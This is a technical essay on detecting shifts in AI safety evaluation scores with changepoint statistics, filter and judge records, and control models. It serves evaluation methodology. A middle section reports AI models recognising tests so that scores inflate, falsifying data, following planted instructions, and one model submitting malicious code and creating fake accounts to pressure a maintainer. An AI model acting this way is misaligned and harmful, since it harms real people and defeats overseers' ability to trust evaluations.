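Suppose a fault lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 40% on the requests it affects. If it affects 16% of requests, the overall refusal rate falls by 8 points, which is easy to detect. If it affects 0.8%, the overall rate falls by 0.4 points, and reaching an average z-score of 3.9 on a 200-item evaluation would take more than 800 runs on each side of the break. Averages are therefore a poor way to find a severe fault that affects very few requests.

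A developer can detect such a shift more easily by recording which server or version produced each answer. Suppose faulty servers handle 16% of requests and refuse 70% of them instead of 90%. The overall score falls by 3.2 points, which gives an average z-score of 1.5 in one run against a well-established baseline. The 32 answers from the faulty servers alone give an average z-score of 3.8. Outsiders usually cannot separate the answers this way.

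The scores also depend on how the provider divides traffic between the old and new versions. If it assigns each request at random, the binomial formula still describes the noise. If it moves whole accounts, a tester with one account records a sudden step, and another tester may record the same step days later. If each run goes entirely to one version chosen at random, the scores jump back and forth during the rollout. For two 200-item evaluations that both fall from 90% to 82%, these jumps produce a correlation of about 0.73 between the noise in their scores at the halfway point. Sending requests from several accounts, in random order, would reduce the correlation.

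In a rollout with random assignment, every affected series starts to change at the same time and follows the same path, scaled by the size of its shift. The largest shifts become detectable first, so searching each series separately may give different dates even though the update had a single start.

### Fitting one sudden step to a gradual fall

Suppose a 200-item evaluation has a refusal rate of 90% for ten runs. A rollout then lowers it to 88%, 86%, 84% and 82% over the next four runs, and it stays at 82% for another six. The table shows the fit of one sudden step to these scores, with no noise added and a standard error of 2.1 points per run. The last column gives the probability of each date if all dates were equally likely beforehand.

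| Break placed after run | Estimated fall | z-score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (true start) | 6.8 | 7.2 | 4% |
| 11 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 49% |
| 12 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 44% |
| 13 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 3% |

The step model detects the fall easily. A sudden drop of 8 points after run 10 would have had a z-score of 8.4, so the gradual arrival weakens the signal by only about a tenth. But the estimated date is one or two runs late, and the estimated fall is too small.

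Pooling makes the dating error worse. If all twenty evaluations in a suite fell in this way, the step model would favour run 11 over run 10 by more than 10²⁰ to 1, and no sensible prior weight on the official release date could outweigh that. The calculation would be correct if the change were a sudden step. Because it wasn't, the extra series only add confidence in the wrong date.

When scores are more precise, a search can report several breaks for one rollout. With 2,000 items instead of 200, a search with a penalty of 2 × ln n per break would report three breaks in the same noise-free scores. A developer could mistake these breaks for three updates.

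Live monitoring detects a gradual change later than a sudden one. With a well-established baseline and an alarm threshold of 3, a sudden 8-point drop would typically raise an alarm on the first run, while the gradual drop would take until the third.

A developer that knows the rollout dates can avoid most of this by leaving out the runs in which both versions were live. Comparing the ten runs before the rollout with the seven at 82% gives a z-score of 7.7 and the correct fall of 8 points. If the developer has also logged w, it can fit the scores to w and use every run, but this raises the z-score only slightly, to 7.8.

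### Looking for the start of a trend

Behaviour may drift over many training checkpoints, with no rollout log to show when the drift began. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, adapt Xie and Siegmund's mixture statistic to this case. They assume that the average of each affected series starts to rise or fall in a straight line at a common date, with a different slope for each series. For a candidate start, let i count the runs since then, and let y be the deviation from the old average in standard deviations. The z-score for a trend is

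U = sum of (i × y) ÷ √(sum of i²)

For a gradual shift, later runs get more weight because the results have moved further by then. The rest of the procedure is the same as for sudden shifts.

The detection delay grows slowly as the trend gets weaker, because the deviation keeps increasing. The delay is roughly proportional to the cube root of the ratio of the threshold to the sum of the squared slopes. Halving every slope therefore makes the delay about 1.6 times as long, whereas halving a sudden shift makes it about four times as long.

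In simulations by Cao and colleagues, the slope method was not much faster than the ordinary mixture statistic for sudden shifts, but it dated the start of the change far more accurately. The slope method is therefore worth considering if an auditor wants to find the responsible training step, though the ordinary statistic is enough if they only need an alarm.

Subtracting each score from the next seems simpler because it turns a steady trend into a constant shift, but it also doubles the variance. In the rollout example, each difference would have 2 points of signal and a standard deviation of 3 points. When Cao and colleagues tried it on simulated readings from aircraft engines, a trend that was plain in the original data almost disappeared.

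When a change levels off, as a rollout does once everyone has the new version, a trend model has the opposite problem and can place the start too early. In the example, the best trend fitted to all twenty runs, with the 90% baseline known, starts two runs before the rollout. Restricting the search to recent runs limits this error but makes slow drift harder to find. The method also assumes that all affected series start to drift together, and Cao and colleagues left delays between series to future work.

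### Giving each series its own date

Evaluations may shift in different runs because an update arrives partway through a run. If a suite takes four days and an update arrives after day two, the evaluations from days three and four change in that run and the rest change in the next. Recording a time for each evaluation, instead of one date for the whole run, solves this without a new statistic. The developer can then test a candidate calendar time by splitting each series at that time.

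Other lags are harder to remove, for instance when a provider updates its API before its app. Zhang and Mei, in *Asymptotic Statistical Properties of Communication-Efficient Quickest Detection Schemes in Sensor Networks*, model this by giving each series its own unknown delay after the event. An infinite delay means the event never affects that series.

Mei's statistic, which Xie and Siegmund used as a comparison, allows for such delays. For each series, it keeps a running total of the evidence for a harmful shift of an assumed size δ:

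W(t) = the larger of 0 and W(t − 1) + δy − δ²/2

Here y is the latest score, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the change, with positive values meaning worse. W is Page's CUSUM, and resetting it to zero has the same effect as choosing the best starting date for that series. The procedure adds W across the suite and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

Suppose five evaluations each worsen by one standard deviation of a single run's score, with the breaks one run apart. Ten runs after the first break, the five have been worse for 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 runs. With δ = 1, each evaluation's W grows by half a unit per run on average after its break, so the sum of W is 20, ignoring noise. The sum of U²/2 with one common date reaches only about 17. If the breaks are five runs apart, then 25 runs after the first break the sum of W is 37.5 and the sum of U²/2 is about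 29.

Allowing each series its own change date adds noise, because the method also picks out the most suspicious date in every unaffected series. This helps to explain why Mei's procedure was slower to detect changes than the mixture statistic in Xie and Siegmund's simulations, where all the changes happened at once. A common date is therefore probably still better when the lags are only a run or two.

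Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, showed that as false alarms become rarer, the detection delay approaches the shortest possible, whichever series are affected. According to Xie and Siegmund, this no longer holds if the assumed distributions are wrong, for example because δ is not the true shift. Even with the right δ, the sum performs poorly in practice when only a few series change.

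In *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016) reduce the noise by leaving out small values of W. They add only the values above a cutoff, only the amounts by which values exceed it, or only the few largest values. The analysis by Zhang and Mei helps set the cutoff. An unaffected series has a W above ln(1/η) at most a fraction η of the time, so with a cutoff of ln 10 (about 2.3), at most two of twenty unchanged evaluations would contribute noise in any run, on average.

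Mei's statistic sums the evidence from all the evaluations, however far apart their breaks are. If results on two evaluations worsened three months apart and neither has recovered, both still add to the total. An alarm is therefore good evidence that results across the suite have worsened, but it does not show that one update was responsible.

### Linked series and limited lags

A middle course is to let the dates differ, but only by a limited amount and only among series that are likely to change together. Hallgren, Heard and Turcotte (2021), in *Changepoint detection on a graph of time series*, do this with a Bayesian model. The user draws a graph in which a link joins any two series that are likely to break together. The prior probability of a pattern of breaks is then proportional to

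product over dates of exp(a × number of breaks + λ × number of linked pairs that both break)

The parameter a is the log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), of a break in a series when none of its linked neighbours breaks, so it sets how strong the evidence for an isolated break must be. Each linked neighbour that breaks multiplies the prior odds by exp(λ), and the series are independent when λ = 0. This prior can link two cyber evaluations to each other and leave out self-harm conversations, whereas BASIC treats all series alike.

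Hallgren and colleagues suggest setting λ to a fraction of |a| divided by the largest number of links any series has. If four cyber evaluations are all linked to each other, p is 2% and the fraction is 0.8, λ is about 1.04. The Bayes factor needed for even odds of a break in one evaluation is then 49 if no neighbour breaks, 17 if one does, 6 if two do and 2 if all three do.

The scaling is important. If a developer linked all twenty evaluations in a suite and set λ to 2, the 190 linked pairs would outweigh the twenty penalties for a break. The prior would then make it almost certain that every evaluation breaks on every date.

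To allow lags, Hallgren and colleagues apply this prior to hidden common dates instead of the observed ones. Each actual break follows its hidden date by a lag of 0 to w runs, where w is the window length and every lag is equally likely. In simulations with 30 series of 300 points, they staggered the breaks by up to 30 points, so that no two neighbouring series changed at once. Allowing lags gave more accurate results than requiring identical dates, and the advantage grew with the stagger. A fixed window also tended to do better than one the model had to estimate, so a developer that knows how long its rollouts last should set the window to match.

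They also tested the model on a month of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a red team of authorised attackers had used 103 accounts. They analysed these together with 103 legitimate accounts, and linked two accounts if both had logged in from the same computer on the same day. As λ increased, the model detected more breaks in the red-team accounts but not in the legitimate ones. Allowing lags tended to increase the red-team detections further, as one would expect if attackers move from one account to the next.

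This is encouraging evidence for using known links, but the test conditions favoured the method. Half the accounts belonged to the red team, far more than in a real network. Those accounts also tended to have more links, and the prior helps well-connected series more, so part of the advantage may come from the shape of the graph. For a safety suite, the developer would have to draw the links from its knowledge of how the evaluations work, and nobody has tested how well that works.

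Breaks can also tend to occur in some series shortly before others, as when an earthquake reaches nearby sensors first. *Network Modeling of Asynchronous Change-Points in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) models this ordering between leading and lagging series. The approach would suit a provider that always updates one platform before another.

### The price of a wider window

A window makes a break in one series less useful for detecting a break in another. In the earlier BASIC example, a confirmed break in one series meant a 40% chance that another broke at the same run. With lags of up to three runs, that 40% is spread over seven runs, with only 10% on the run of the confirmed break. If the second series' data support a break at that run alone, even odds of a break require a Bayes factor of 6 instead of 1.5. The loss is smaller when breaks at neighbouring runs also fit the data well, as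 they often do.

A wider window also makes unrelated breaks more likely to be mistaken for one event. Suppose each of twenty evaluations has a 0.2% chance per run of breaking for a reason specific to that evaluation, such as a change to its test software. The next table gives the chance that at least one such break falls close enough to a given break to look related.

| Longest lag | Runs within reach | Chance of an unrelated break |
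|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4% |
| 3 | 7 | 23% |
| 7 | 15 | 43% |

Frequent releases make this worse. OpenAI rolled out a GPT-4o update, changed the system prompt and rolled the update back within six days, so a one-week window could have merged these changes into a single event. The deterioration and the recovery have opposite signs, which would help to separate them, but two harmful updates in the same week would be hard to tell apart.

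### Coarser time bins

The simplest way to tolerate lags is to average the daily scores into weekly ones and use an ordinary shared-changepoint model. A four-day rollout then falls within one week or across two, and small timing differences between evaluations mostly disappear. 100 daily runs become about 14 weekly scores, and having fewer candidate dates lowers the detection threshold from a z-score of about 3.5 to about 2.9.

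Weekly bins date a break only to the nearest week or so, and an alarm may have to wait until the week ends. They also dilute short episodes. If a faulty update lowers refusals by 8 points for three days, the weekly average falls by 3.4 points. Against a well-established baseline, that weekly drop has a z-score of about 4.3, compared with 6.5 for the three bad days alone.

A developer can keep the daily scores and run both a daily and a weekly analysis, dividing the false-alarm budget between them. The daily analysis would detect short, severe failures, and the weekly one would combine smaller changes that arrived on slightly different days.

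## When many scores move at once, is it the model that changed?

A changepoint detector estimates when scores shifted, and perhaps which ones, but not why. Retraining is one of several things that can cause a lasting shift in many safety scores at once. The provider may have changed a filter that blocks requests before the model answers. The tester may have switched to a new judge model or edited the items. The model may be running with a different reasoning setting, or it may have become better at recognising tests. Extra runs average out run-to-run noise but not the effects of these changes, so they make the break look more certain without identifying its cause.

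### Biology refusals that changed after release

The clearest examples come from SecureBio, which tested the early GPT-6.2 variants. *BioTIER*, by its researchers Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark of 542 biology prompts written by 15 experts. A model should refuse 398 of them for ordinary users, because they cover subjects such as evading DNA order screening. It should answer the other 144, which are harmless, although some come close to dangerous subjects. The refuse score is the share of the 398 that the model refuses, and the permit score is the share of the 144 that it answers.

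Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. They counted a refusal if the provider's API reported blocking the request. Otherwise, three judge models voted on whether the reply contained the requested information, and reached a consensus about 96% of the time. An empty reply with no readable reasoning also counted as a refusal.

On 2 July 2026, they re-ran four of the models with the same prompts and grading. Only weeks had passed, but three of the four refuse scores had moved a long way:

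| Model | Refuse score in May | Refuse score in July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

No permit score moved by more than about two points. The 398 hazardous prompts cover 29 themes, and within each AI model the shifts were spread across many themes and mostly went in the same direction. With enough runs, a shared-changepoint model with each theme as a series would have indicated a dense break in three of the four AI models.

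For Gemini, that break probably came from outside the model. None of Gemini's refusals came from the API in May, but almost all of them did in July, which suggests that Google had added a filter or made an existing one stricter.

SecureBio has since begun running the benchmark regularly. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5's permit score rose from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% on 5 November, which means it answered about 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts. Its refuse score stayed near 99%. The refuse score of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80%, which means it refused about 34 fewer of the 398 hazardous prompts, and its permit score rose slightly. Most other models' scores held steady.

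SecureBio traced both changes to how often the API blocked requests. For Claude, this fits Anthropic's statement that it had kept reducing false positives from its safety classifiers. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even with one reply per prompt, the binomial formula would give z-scores of about 3.4 for Opus and 3.3 for Grok.

A filter change still matters for safety. Grok 4.7 now answers more hazardous questions, and which layer let a request through makes no difference to someone seeking dangerous information. But the remedy is different, because xAI would need to examine its filter rather than its training data.

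The pattern of scores does not identify a filter change either. In the July re-runs, the refuse scores moved and the permit scores held. The reverse happened for Opus 5.5, so a suite containing only harmful requests would have missed that change.

### Recording the kind of refusal

SecureBio could find the cause because it had recorded whether the API or the model refused. Many published scores combine the two kinds of refusal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, counts provider blocks and empty replies as BioTIER refusals without sending them to its judge models. This is a reasonable measure of what a user receives, but it can hide a fault. If a broken server returned empty replies to one request in ten, a refuse score of 50% would rise to 55% and a permit score of 100% would fall to 90%, which would look like a stricter safety policy.

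API blocks can make up most of a refusal score. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* found that they outnumbered the model's own refusals in most of the setups it tested. With GPT-5.5, the API blocked 40% of routine research tasks. Testers should therefore track API blocks, model refusals, and empty replies as separate series.

Counting filter blocks and model refusals separately still doesn't show how the model would have answered the blocked prompts. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro itself refused 45.5% of the hazardous prompts. If the July filter had blocked 73.5% of prompts regardless of how the model would have answered, an unchanged model should have refused about 45% of the remainder, or 12% of all the prompts. It refused almost none. Either the filter caught nearly everything the model would have refused, or the model itself had become more compliant, and the published scores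 are consistent with both explanations.

Testing the model without the filter would settle whether the filter caused the shift. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the API's biological filter off throughout. OpenAI also runs many of its own safety evaluations without the finished product's safeguards. If a suite includes scores with and without the filter, a break only in the filtered scores points to the filter, while a break in both points to the model or the test. Outside testers rarely get unfiltered access after release.

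### New judges, edited tests and longer reasoning

When a tester replaces the judge model, grading the stored answers again shows how much of a break came from the judge. Suppose a refusal rate falls from 90% to 85% in a month when both the tested model and the judge changed. The tester has kept every reply and grades both sets with both judges:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from before the update | 90% | 86% |
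| Answers from after the update | 89% | 85% |

The new judge accounts for four points of the fall and the model for one. The estimate of the judge's effect is precise because both judges grade the same answers and only the labels that differ between them affect the estimate, as in McNemar's test.

Rescoring requires the complete replies and a working copy of the old judge. BioTIER's three judges are hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which their providers could change or withdraw. An open-weight judge on the tester's own hardware avoids that risk. Another safeguard is to have the judge regrade the same few hundred human-labelled answers in every run.

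Old answers don't help if the test itself has changed, and even a small edit can have a large effect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra performed malicious actions, such as attacks on outside software projects, in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. If a tester had made that edit on the day of a model update, the rate of malicious actions would have fallen from 12% to 0.4%, and the drop could have been wrongly attributed to the update.

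Mistakes in running a test have the same effect. OpenAI published Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical evaluation, on 3 September and revised them on 22 September because of a misconfiguration. Outsiders often have too little information to spot such problems. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), two Stanford researchers complain that the system card doesn't even give the number of items in one internal benchmark.

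A bridging run measures the effect of editing a test by running one unchanged model on both the old and new versions. OpenAI made this comparison possible for Astra when it updated some of its alignment evaluations in September and published Astra's results on the new versions. A tester can then start a new series at the edit, or adjust the old scores by the measured difference. The adjustment is only approximate for other models, because the edit may affect them differently.

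Testers should record the reasoning setting separately, since turning reasoning off was enough to expose a large shift in Kaplan's fine-tuned models. Recording only the setting's label is not enough, because the same label can come to mean a different amount of reasoning. Marshall and colleagues tested models at their highest public reasoning settings where they could, and a provider can raise that maximum at any time. OpenAI warns that the length of a model's reasoning may change during training even at the same requested effort. Testers should therefore log the number of reasoning tokens in every run and, after a break in the scores, repeat the suite at the old setting if the provider still offers it.

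### Subtracting the control model's change

A control model is an unchanged model that goes through the same suite in every run. If its scores move too, something in the measurement has probably changed. The simplest correction subtracts the control's change from the tested model's change, a method economists call difference in differences.

Suppose a 200-item evaluation has ten runs on each side of an update:

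| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 90% | 84% | −6 |
| Control model | 70% | 66% | −4 |
| Difference | | | −2 |

The tested model's fall looks conclusive by itself, with a z-score of 5.7. Subtracting the control's change leaves a fall of two points and a z-score of 1.1. The z-score drops partly because the control's own sampling noise raises the standard error from 1.1 to 1.8 points. Running the control more often reduces this noise, and an open-weight control is usually cheap to run.

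Subtraction assumes that the measurement change moved both models' scores by the same number of points, which may be wrong. If the new judge instead rejects a fixed share of the replies the old judge counted as refusals, the control has kept 66 ÷ 70, or 94%, of its refusals. Keeping the same share would take the tested model from 90% to 84.9%, so its own change would be about one point, not two. The choice between subtracting and scaling matters less when the control's scores are close to the tested model's.

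The control also has to answer in ways similar to the tested model. A judge might become stricter only about replies that refuse at first and then give partial help. If the control always refuses flatly or answers in full, its scores will not move, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the tested model changed. Rescoring the tested model's stored answers avoids this problem, so a tester should use both methods.

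Claude Opus 4.8 was an accidental control in the July re-runs, and its steady score suggests that the prompts and judges had not changed much. But it already refuses 95% of the prompts, so its score had little room to rise if the judges began labelling more replies as refusals. If the API issued many of those refusals, the judges never saw them. The other three models provide better evidence. Under the same judges, one model's score rose and two fell, whereas uniformly harsher or more lenient judges would have moved all three in the same direction.

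A hosted model is a poor control because its provider may update it. OpenAI notes that the comparison figures for older models in its system card may come from later versions of those models and may differ from their launch scores. The tester should have the control's weights and a fixed copy of the software that runs them.

Even a perfect control cannot correct for a change that affects only the tested model, such as a filter, a new reasoning setting or better recognition of tests. Together with the other records, it narrows the list of causes:

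| Cause of the break | Does the control move? | Does grading every answer with the old judge remove the break? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New judge | Usually | Yes | Labels change on stored answers |
| Edited items or test software | Usually | No | A bridging run shows the same shift |
| Provider's filter | No | No | The share of API blocks changes |
| Reasoning setting | No | No | The length of the reasoning changes |
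| Better recognition of tests | No | No | The model may mention tests more often |
| Different behaviour | No | No | None that is specific to this cause |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol across a new set of alignment evaluations. According to OpenAI, the share of runs in which the model tried to get around a warning fell from 64% for Sol to 19% for Astra. In simulated workplaces, the rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. Astra also never followed improper instructions that testers planted on a message board, while Sol followed them 52% of the time.

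The model also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested after the same update. In simulated coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI has acknowledged elsewhere that such awareness has influenced alignment evaluations of current models. The scores may therefore have improved together because of better training, better recognition of tests, or both.

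A simple model shows why the scores cannot separate these explanations:

score = a × good conduct when the model recognises a test + (1 − a) × good conduct when it does not

Here a is the share of tests that the model recognises. What matters for safety is mostly its conduct when it does not think it is in a test. Suppose the model always behaves well when it recognises one:

| | Tests recognised | Good conduct in unrecognised tests | Score |
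|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10% | 80% | 82% |
| After, if the model behaves better | 10% | 90% | 91% |
| After, if it recognises more tests | 55% | 80% | 91% |
| After, if it recognises more and behaves worse | 70% | 70% | 91% |

The hypotheses in the last three rows predict the same score, so the Bayes factor between any two of them is 1 however many runs the tester adds. Adding evaluations doesn't help either, because each one has its own unknown recognition rate. A shared-changepoint model could therefore identify the date of the change with certainty without showing whether conduct outside tests had improved, worsened or stayed the same. Evidence on that has to come from something other than the scores.

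One source of evidence is the model's written reasoning. OpenAI uses the term metagaming for reasoning about how a response will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and says that evaluations where this appears can be treated like ones the model saw in training. A tester could record the metagaming rate as an extra series and be suspicious of any improvement that coincides with a jump in that rate. But the rate can't be used to correct the scores, because it measures how often the model thinks about tests, not how much this changes its behaviour.

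Anthropic's figures have a similar gap. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activations of Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated conversations. In 43% of the conversations, Anthropic linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

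More realistic tests provide better evidence. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of its coding agent, Codex, and had Astra and Sol continue them with simulated tools. Astra's continuations received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. The reduction was about 57% after excluding tasks where either model mentioned a test. Suspicion that the models voiced therefore does not explain the improvement, though recognising a test without saying so still might. A judge model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

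Results from outside OpenAI are less reassuring. Apollo Research, an independent tester, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises the same objection to OpenAI's own tests. Not every test showed an improvement either. UK AISI reported that Astra attacked outside software projects in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

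Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI described an agent that worked out the institute's name from inside a sandbox, an isolated test environment, despite countermeasures. A tester can still write two versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible. If scores improved only on the obvious version, that would suggest the model was recognising the test. A real change in behaviour would be more likely if scores improved on both, provided the model could not recognise the second version in some other way.

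Recognising a test can also make a model's scores worse, because the model may behave recklessly if it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

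UK AISI's researchers recreated the test in simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Belief in a simulation is therefore a weak excuse for bad behaviour, and the paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model mentions a simulation.

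Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested was the reason. Once the records rule out a measurement fault, a joint decline justifies an investigation even if the model suspected a test. But a joint improvement needs support from tests the model is unlikely to recognise before a developer relaxes any safeguard.

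## How small a shift could a suite of twenty evaluations detect?

A hypothetical suite has 20 evaluations, each with 200 items and a long-run score of 90% safe answers. The developer runs it 16 times on one model, then releases an update on a known date. All figures for this suite are calculated, not measured. After eight runs of the updated model, the suite would usually detect a fall of 0.7 percentage points in every evaluation if the noise is independent across evaluations, or 1.7 points if the noise in every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.3. A fall in only one evaluation would have to be about 3.8 points for the suite to usually detect it.

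### From scores to z-scores

The binomial formula gives each score a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or 2.12 points. With n runs after the update, the difference between their average and the average of the 16 earlier runs has a standard error of

2.12 × √(1/n + 1/16)

which is 2.19 points after one run and 0.92 after eight.

Suppose the update lowers every score by 2 points. After one run, each evaluation's z-score averages 2 ÷ 2.19, or 0.9. Adding the 20 z-scores and dividing by √20 gives 4.1. If the noise correlation between evaluations is 0.3, the sum has 6.7 times the variance, so the result must also be divided by √6.7, which gives 1.6. After eight runs with the same correlation, the result is 3.8.

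Suppose instead that the update lowers two scores by 6 points and leaves the other 18 unchanged. Each of the two has an average z-score of 2.7 after one run and 6.5 after eight, but the change barely shows in the sum.

| Calculated average z-score | One run after | Eight runs after |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 fall by 2 points: each evaluation | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| All 20 fall by 2 points: sum, independent errors | 4.1 | 9.7 |
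| All 20 fall by 2 points: sum, correlation 0.3 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Two fall by 6 points: each of the two | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Two fall by 6 points: sum, independent errors | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Two fall by 6 points: sum, correlation 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

With a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 2.33 for the sum and 3.29 for the largest of the 20 z-scores. After one run with correlated errors, the sum would detect the 2-point fall 23% of the time, and the largest z-score would detect the 6-point falls about half the time. After eight runs, these rates rise to 92% and almost 100%.

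To detect a fall 80% of the time, its average z-score must exceed the threshold by 0.84. That gives the smallest detectable falls, in points:

| What falls (calculated) | One run after | Eight runs after |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 evaluations, independent errors | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| All 20 evaluations, correlation 0.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| One evaluation | 9.0 | 3.8 |

The total noise in each score is fixed at 2.12 points in these figures, so a correlation of 0.3 means a shared error of about 1.2 points and a separate error of about 1.8. If the judge's error is instead added to the full binomial error, the correlated sums of 1.6 and 3.8 fall to 1.3 and 3.1.

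If the developer does all eight runs in one afternoon and the judge scores them all equally harshly, the correlated sum is 1.7, barely better than with a single run.

### Searching for the date and looking again

The thresholds so far assume one test at one date. A developer who doesn't know the date has 23 candidate dates in a record of 24 runs. A developer who tests after every run also has eight chances of a false alarm. Chen, Wang and Samworth (2020), in *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection*, caution against simply repeating an offline test as data arrive, because the tests are numerous and strongly dependent on each other.

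A safe correction divides the 1% equally among all the tests. Searching every date after each of runs 17 to 24 requires 16 + 17 + … + 23 = 156 tests, one for each combination of run and date. The detection rates below are for the 2-point fall with correlated errors. They count only the final test at the true date, so the real rates would be somewhat higher.

| Calculated for a 1% false-alarm rate | Threshold for the sum | Detection rate | Threshold for the largest z-score |
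|---|---|---|---|
| Known date, one test | 2.33 | 92% | 3.29 |
| Known date, a test after each of eight runs | 3.02 | 77% | 3.84 |
| Unknown date, one test after run 24 | 3.33 | 67% | 4.09 |
| Unknown date, a test after each of eight runs | 3.83 | 47% | 4.51 |

The 6-point falls would exceed even the highest threshold after eight runs, and usually after three. Not knowing when the shift happened therefore matters much more for a small, widespread decline than for a large one in two evaluations.

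### Setting the threshold by simulation

Dividing the 1% equally is stricter than necessary, because tests on overlapping data tend to give false alarms together. Simulation avoids this. The developer simulates thousands of records of an unchanged suite, runs the whole detector on each, and notes its highest value. It then sets the threshold so that only 1% of these maximums exceed it.

*gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python package that automates this. In one example, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is set from 20,000 simulated records of 100 points each. Using more records makes the threshold more reliable, because a threshold for a 1% rate depends on the 200 most extreme records out of 20,000, but on only the ten most extreme out of 1,000.

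For continuous monitoring, the developer can instead aim for an average run length, the average time until a false alarm. If false alarms arrive at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in that time is 1/e, or about 37%. To get one false alarm a year from a daily suite, the developer would simulate year-long records and choose the alarm threshold that 37% of them never reach. Chen and colleagues used this method with a target of 5,000 observations, and the run lengths in their simulations were close to it.

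A constant threshold will eventually give a false alarm if monitoring never stops. gridcp can limit the chance of ever giving one by slowly raising the threshold as the record grows. When Moen and colleagues ran the detector from their example on records 100 times as long as those used to set the threshold, the false-alarm rate stayed close to 5%.

The simulated suites need the same noise as the real one. Each simulated run can be made by drawing a shared judge error, adding it to the 20 underlying rates, and then drawing the number of safe answers for each evaluation. The package accepts records made this way. This method would be better than resampling blocks of consecutive real runs from an unchanged model. Resampling would preserve the correlation between evaluations by keeping each run's 20 scores together, and some of the correlation over time by keeping neighbouring runs together.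 But 16 real runs are too few, because a simulated record could never contain a score worse than the worst of the 16.

The developer should also re-estimate the baseline and the noise for each simulated record. If they estimate each evaluation's noise from 16 runs and treat the estimate as exact, the 3.29 threshold gives false alarms about 5% of the time instead of 1%. The correct threshold would be 4.07.

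The developer doesn't need to estimate any correlations to use the sum, because the run-to-run variation of the suite's average already includes their effect. Estimating that variation from 16 runs raises the threshold from 2.33 to 2.60 and lowers the detection rate for the 2-point fall from 92% to about 86%.

### Choosing a statistic and reporting the result

A mixture statistic can replace the separate tests of the sum and the largest z-score, but it needs a value for p0, the assumed share of affected evaluations. Chen and colleagues compared several choices and found that 1/√N, where N is the number of series, was the most competitive overall. For 20 evaluations that is 0.22. Cao and colleagues suggest updating p0 from the data by counting the series whose z-scores pass a cutoff. A developer who does this also has to update p0 the same way in the simulated suites.

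*Efficient sparsity adaptive changepoint estimation* (2023) shows how much the choice of statistic can matter. Its simulations, shown below, used 100 series of 200 points, and all the methods had false-alarm rates below 2%. The strength of the change differs between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Series affected, of 100 | ESAC | SUBSET | Inspect | Double CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
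| 1 | 85% | 89% | 23% | 8% |
| 5 | 95% | 96% | 91% | 78% |
| 24 | 70% | 57% | 67% | 81% |
| 100 | 68% | 54% | 55% | 82% |

Double CUSUM is the best of the four methods at detecting widespread changes but is almost useless when only one series changes. ESAC, the method the paper proposes, is not far behind the best method in any row, so it is a safer choice when nobody can predict how many evaluations an update will affect.

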